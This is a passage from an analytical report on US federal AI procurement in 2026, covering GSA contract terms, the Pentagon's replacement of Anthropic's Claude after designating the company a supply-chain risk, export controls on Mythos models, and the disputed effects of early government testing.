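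Two programmes that succeeded are also a selective sample, because at least one other failed. In 1990 the government began requiring agencies to buy network equipment that followed the OSI international standards. The government bought a lot of equipment, but other buyers together bought more, and most of them preferred the protocols the internet now uses. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

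### How far the terms can spread

Federal sales are a small part of a leading laboratory's business. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's use of their chatbots for a dollar, so they can't have been after the immediate income. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about $100 million a year. By May 2026 the company had agreed to pay xAI that much every two and a half days for computing power.

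Those dollar offers also suggest how much the laboratories want the government as a customer, whether for prestige, later sales or goodwill. Tillipman adds that every other developer had watched what happened to Anthropic. But the most damaging threat to Anthropic was Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from dealing with it at all, which a court has since set aside. Losing a contract is a much weaker threat. Resellers and integrators that depend on federal work have far more to lose, but they are the companies least able to change a model.

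Suppliers can also refuse the terms. Some companies warned GSA that the June terms might push them to sell to agencies through other contracts. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, told Will that parts of the final clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the public sector. If enough companies stay away, agencies get worse products or GSA changes its terms, as it has already done twice. Existing Schedule holders have less freedom to refuse because, as Bradley explains, they get 60 days to accept a change to their contracts or risk losing them. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule on 6 November.

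A company that accepts the government's terms can often apply them only to a separate product. Anthropic made Claude Gov for national security customers, and the large cloud companies run separate government regions. So FedRAMP controls entry to the federal market but doesn't set the rules for cloud services sold to other customers. Section 508's accessibility requirements spread further because making two versions of a product costs more than making one accessible version. Whether a term spreads probably depends more on how the cost of separate versions compares with the cost of a single one than on how strict the term is.

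A developer can easily meet most of the GSA clause without changing anything for other customers, for example by deleting an agency's data sooner or giving the model standing instructions to answer political questions cautiously. Private buyers may still copy the terms they find useful. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that companies ask their AI vendors for the same terms as GSA, including notice of changes and a chance to test a new model before losing access to the old one. But this is one consultant's advice rather than a market standard, and a private company has less bargaining power than GSA.

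Pre-release testing is much harder to confine to government sales, because the NSA would examine the underlying model. A developer usually sells versions of one model to agencies and to everyone else, so if it waits for the NSA to win federal work, its other customers may wait too. Tillipman's warning is most persuasive here, but it remains a prediction. Neither Crowell & Moring's account of the June clause nor Will's account of the final one mentions the NSA's tests as a condition of sale. An agency could still award bidders points for undergoing them in its next tender, and companies might not notice until they read the scoring rules.

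## Does direct involvement make governments safer and better supplied?

Pentagon officials expected that removing Anthropic would make their supply of AI more dependable. Supporters of early testing expected defenders to fix software flaws before attackers exploited them. Opponents predicted that American companies would lose time and customers. By December 2026, there was decent evidence about supply but much less about security, and most claims about industry were still forecasts.

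### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

Until early 2026, Claude was the only model the Pentagon allowed on classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in March that explaining this dependence to Hegseth had been "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" (Fortune, 2026).

Removing Claude affected far more work than one would guess from Anthropic's own agreement, which was worth up to $200 million. Staff used Claude to search large datasets and its coding tool, Claude Code, to write software (Air Force Times, 2026). Claude Code had also produced prompts and workflows for Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting that the military was using in the war with Iran. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion.

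Installing a different model is quick, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American, but rebuilding everything connected to it takes much longer. For example, a workflow might use Claude to list the vehicles mentioned in a hundred intercepted messages, with times and grid references, so that a second program can map them. A new model might write the times in another format, which would leave the map blank. Or it might miss vehicles that a message only implies, and the map would omit them without any visible error. For each workflow, somebody has to rewrite the instructions and check the output against cases with known answers.

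In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month only to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that month that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, while the official deadline was six months. Some staff delayed on purpose, and the chief information officer of one federal agency was counting on the two sides to settle first. An official said people were again doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Microsoft Excel.

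The Pentagon finished much sooner than Saunders's estimate implied, but slightly after its own deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September, a week after the six-month deadline, Michael estimated that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. Maven had switched "months ago", and he expected the rest to follow by the end of September. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations.

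Michael ran the policy and Sankar sells the software, so neither is a neutral judge of how smoothly it went. Michael's 90% was a spoken estimate, and he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

It is unclear how the Pentagon beat the estimate of 12 to 18 months. Officials may have started certifying other models before the talks with Anthropic collapsed, or Saunders may have been too pessimistic. They may also have skipped steps, since Hegseth's January memorandum created a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. If waivers explain the speed, errors that longer testing would have caught may appear later.

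Users disagree about whether the replacements are better. Michael said that people on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. In March, an IT contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. They were describing different versions six months apart, so both could be right.

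Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform on unclassified systems, which already had Google's Gemini. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. Most of that difference probably comes from the platform rather than the models, because the official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox, and Claude would have had the same limits there.

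The Pentagon would probably have ended up with several suppliers even without the designation. xAI had agreed to classified work before Hegseth acted, and OpenAI and Google were already negotiating. The designation added a deadline, and the stalling in March suggests that staff would have kept Claude for much longer without one, but it also removed a supplier. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model from any company, because the best model changes every month or even every week. That is a good reason to want four companies available instead of three. Simply letting Anthropic's contract lapse would have left room for the company to return.

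Nobody involved has estimated the total cost of the change, which would have to include Palantir's rebuilding work, the new certifications and the staff hours lost in between.

### How agencies treated the same company

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, Axios pointed out that one part of the government now considered Anthropic too dangerous for its own use and another considered its models too dangerous for foreigners. Those positions are compatible, because an unreliable supplier can make a powerful product. The designation is much harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's own conduct. In April, two sources told Axios that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos, and one said the model was being used more widely within the department.

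The June controls then interrupted some of that use. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency had lost the model by 24 June. The NSA's red teams, who attack American systems to find their weaknesses, had been authorised to use it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme. The controls were aimed at foreigners, but they had apparently also cut off some of the American government's own specialists.

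Lutnick restored access for a list of approved companies and federal agencies on 26 June, so the NSA may have been without it for only about two weeks. By August, officials were describing the agency's work with Mythos again. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, selected American partners in Glasswing kept their preview access after 12 June, so at least some defensive work continued.

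| Agency | What it did about Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Designated the company in March and moved its classified work elsewhere by the autumn |
| NSA | Used Mythos in April despite the designation, partly lost Mythos 5 in June, and was using Mythos in August |
| Commerce Department | Restricted two models in June, then declared good relations in September |
| Energy Department | Cut the company off on Trump's instructions, though its top IT official later said "everybody wants" Claude |
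| Federal Communications Commission | Ordered Claude through a reseller in May and July |

The differences remained in September. On September 2, Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day, Michael posted that the company "is still a designated supply chain risk". Tillipman, the procurement scholar, told FedScoop that this "seems contradictory because it is" (*Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026).

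The communications commission's orders came after Judge Lin had blocked Trump's instruction to all agencies in March. Without her ruling, civilian agencies would presumably have lost Claude too, even though they did not have the Pentagon's specific complaint about autonomous weapons. They therefore kept access in 2026 more because of a court than because officials decided to make exceptions.

### Did early access lead to repairs?

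To prove that early access made anyone safer, someone would have to trace a flaw from its discovery to a failed attack. For example, a tester might find a flaw in software that a hospital uses and report it to the software's maker. The maker would then write a patch, and the hospital would install it before an attacker tried to exploit the flaw and failed.

Officials keep much of this out of public view, which allows rumours to spread. A claim circulated online that the NSA had confirmed a breach by Mythos, but IBTimes UK found no official statement, only a senator's public account of what a general had told him.

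Much of the publicly known defensive work comes from Anthropic's own programme, Glasswing. In April Axios could not establish how the NSA was using Mythos, but reported that other organisations mostly used it to search their own systems for exploitable flaws. Glasswing began that month, and Trump's order did not come until June. Any repairs Glasswing's partners made before then should be credited to Anthropic rather than the government, although some government specialists were also using the programme.

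The cryptography warning of late 2026 is a stronger case for official involvement. The companies found the weaknesses themselves, but the government got others to act on the discovery. A single developer would have struggled to get its competitors to move to new encryption sooner.

Even if officials published the number of flaws found through early access, it would overstate the benefit. Suppose early access turned up 300 flaws and software makers patched 200 before the model's release. If attackers would have exploited only one in twenty of the patched flaws, the head start would have protected users against ten. Even one of those ten could matter a great deal if it was in a hospital's network, so officials would also need to report what each flaw exposed.

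Defenders would have had some head start even without the June order, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos and CAISI was already testing models. The order's main addition is the NSA's classified knowledge of where American systems are weak. That knowledge could be very valuable, but the public cannot tell how often it has changed which flaws people fixed.

The June suspension probably did a little harm. It took Fable from defenders for 18 days and interrupted some of the NSA's own work, while attackers lost very little if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. The suspension would be easier to justify if it stopped one of Mythos's foreign partners from passing the model on, which was apparently one of the officials' worries, but officials have published nothing that would settle whether it did.

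### Harden it or ship it

Trump's order of 2 June gave the Pentagon and CISA 30 days to speed up the defence of government networks against AI. Three days later, his national security memorandum told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, and gave them 120 days, until early October, to develop standard ways of testing the models.

Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?*, a law firm's guide for contractors, identifies several conflicts between the two documents. One is that a developer may have to hold a model back for review while delivering it to soldiers as fast as possible. This conflict mostly disappears when the dates are compared. Suppose a developer gives the government access on 1 September, its trusted partners on 1 October and the public on 1 November. Hegseth wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of public release, so by 1 December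 in this case. The review would have ended two months before that.

The more serious conflict is over testing after the government has bought the model. A program manager has a fixed budget, and each week that engineers spend attacking a model on a practice network delays its delivery to the troops. Ward & Berry note that neither document explains how to choose between testing and speed. The firm expected that, until the standards arrived, some offices would favour speed and others testing, so contractors would face different demands for the same product.

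The Pentagon's security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months. Competitors replaced Claude in the Maven work well within six months of the designation, although their vetting may have begun earlier. Having several models protects the Pentagon if one supplier fails or falls behind, but each new model also brings undiscovered faults, and staff have to test every model. Outsiders can't tell whether classified networks became more secure overall because they can't see the test results.

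Ward & Berry also think open-weight models are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's demand that no company be able to change or disable a system without the government's knowledge. This seems doubtful, because a developer cannot change or disable a copy on an agency's own isolated computers, which is better protection than most contracts offer. The danger is what the developer or someone else may have put into the model before the agency downloaded it. Dealing with that takes more testing, which again means choosing between speed and safety.

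### What happened to the companies

Developers told officials more about their models as 2026 went on, as OpenAI did before launching GPT-5.6 and Anthropic promised to do after the June suspension. Officials were responsible for some of this disclosure and for the list of approved customers that OpenAI had to accept, but less so for the developers' general caution, since Anthropic had held Mythos back before anyone in Washington asked it to.

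The Pentagon's pressure affected contractors sooner than it affected the laboratories. The department ordered contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic and to start phasing it out. Soon after Hegseth's post in February, ten defence start-ups backed by one investor stopped using Claude for defence work, according to McNamee. No court had yet considered his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers later stopped defending it. A small company that depends on Pentagon contracts may lose more by waiting to find out whether a threat is lawful than by changing software.

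Anthropic told the courts that the designation was harming it. MeriTalk reports that in April the D.C. Circuit accepted that the company would "likely suffer some degree of irreparable harm" but thought its interests were "primarily financial in nature". The direct loss was small, because the Pentagon agreement was worth very little compared with what Anthropic spends on computing power. A company with too little computing power to meet demand can also sell other customers the capacity the Pentagon would have used.

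The indirect losses could be much larger, but they are harder to measure because a bank, for example, can choose another supplier without explaining why. Simona Grossi, a law professor who supported Anthropic in the California case, told FedScoop that other companies might avoid Anthropic "for fear of becoming the administration's next target". By autumn Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which suggests that the dispute had not crippled it, but a fast-growing company can lose a lot of business and still grow. Estimating the indirect losses would require comparing Anthropic's sales to military contractors with its sales to similar companies that have no Pentagon work.

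Several of the strongest warnings were about what would happen if the government kept acting as it had in June. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers", as Fortune reported. As far as is publicly known, officials never applied it to everyone. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available after about two weeks, and Anthropic had released a successor to Mythos 5 by September. The prediction was a reasonable objection to the standard, but it remains untested.

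RANE forecast that the limits on American models would slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell theirs abroad. The known delays were too short to test this well. A customer who lost Fable on 12 June could switch the same evening to GPT-5.5 or one of Anthropic's older models, so the most obvious beneficiaries were competitors in the United States. Foreign customers had more reason to consider models from other countries, because they had learned that an American order could cut them off overnight.

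The best way to check RANE's forecast would be to compare the share of foreign customers' use that went to Chinese and open-weight models before and after 12 June. The June controls would not explain all of any rise, because companies were already choosing Chinese models for ordinary tasks to save money. The total delay may be longer than the public record suggests, because outsiders cannot add up the time lost on the unnamed models that VandeHei says officials held back.

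After the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation in September, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning in a brief that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported in October. Their warning is also a forecast. OpenAI, Google and xAI all signed contracts for classified work after seeing what Hegseth had threatened or done to Anthropic, but they signed months before the appeals court upheld the designation. Companies that sell mostly to private customers have the least to lose by giving up Pentagon work. If the former officials are right, the first signs will probably be fewer bids for the Pentagon's AI contracts and higher prices from the companies that still bid.
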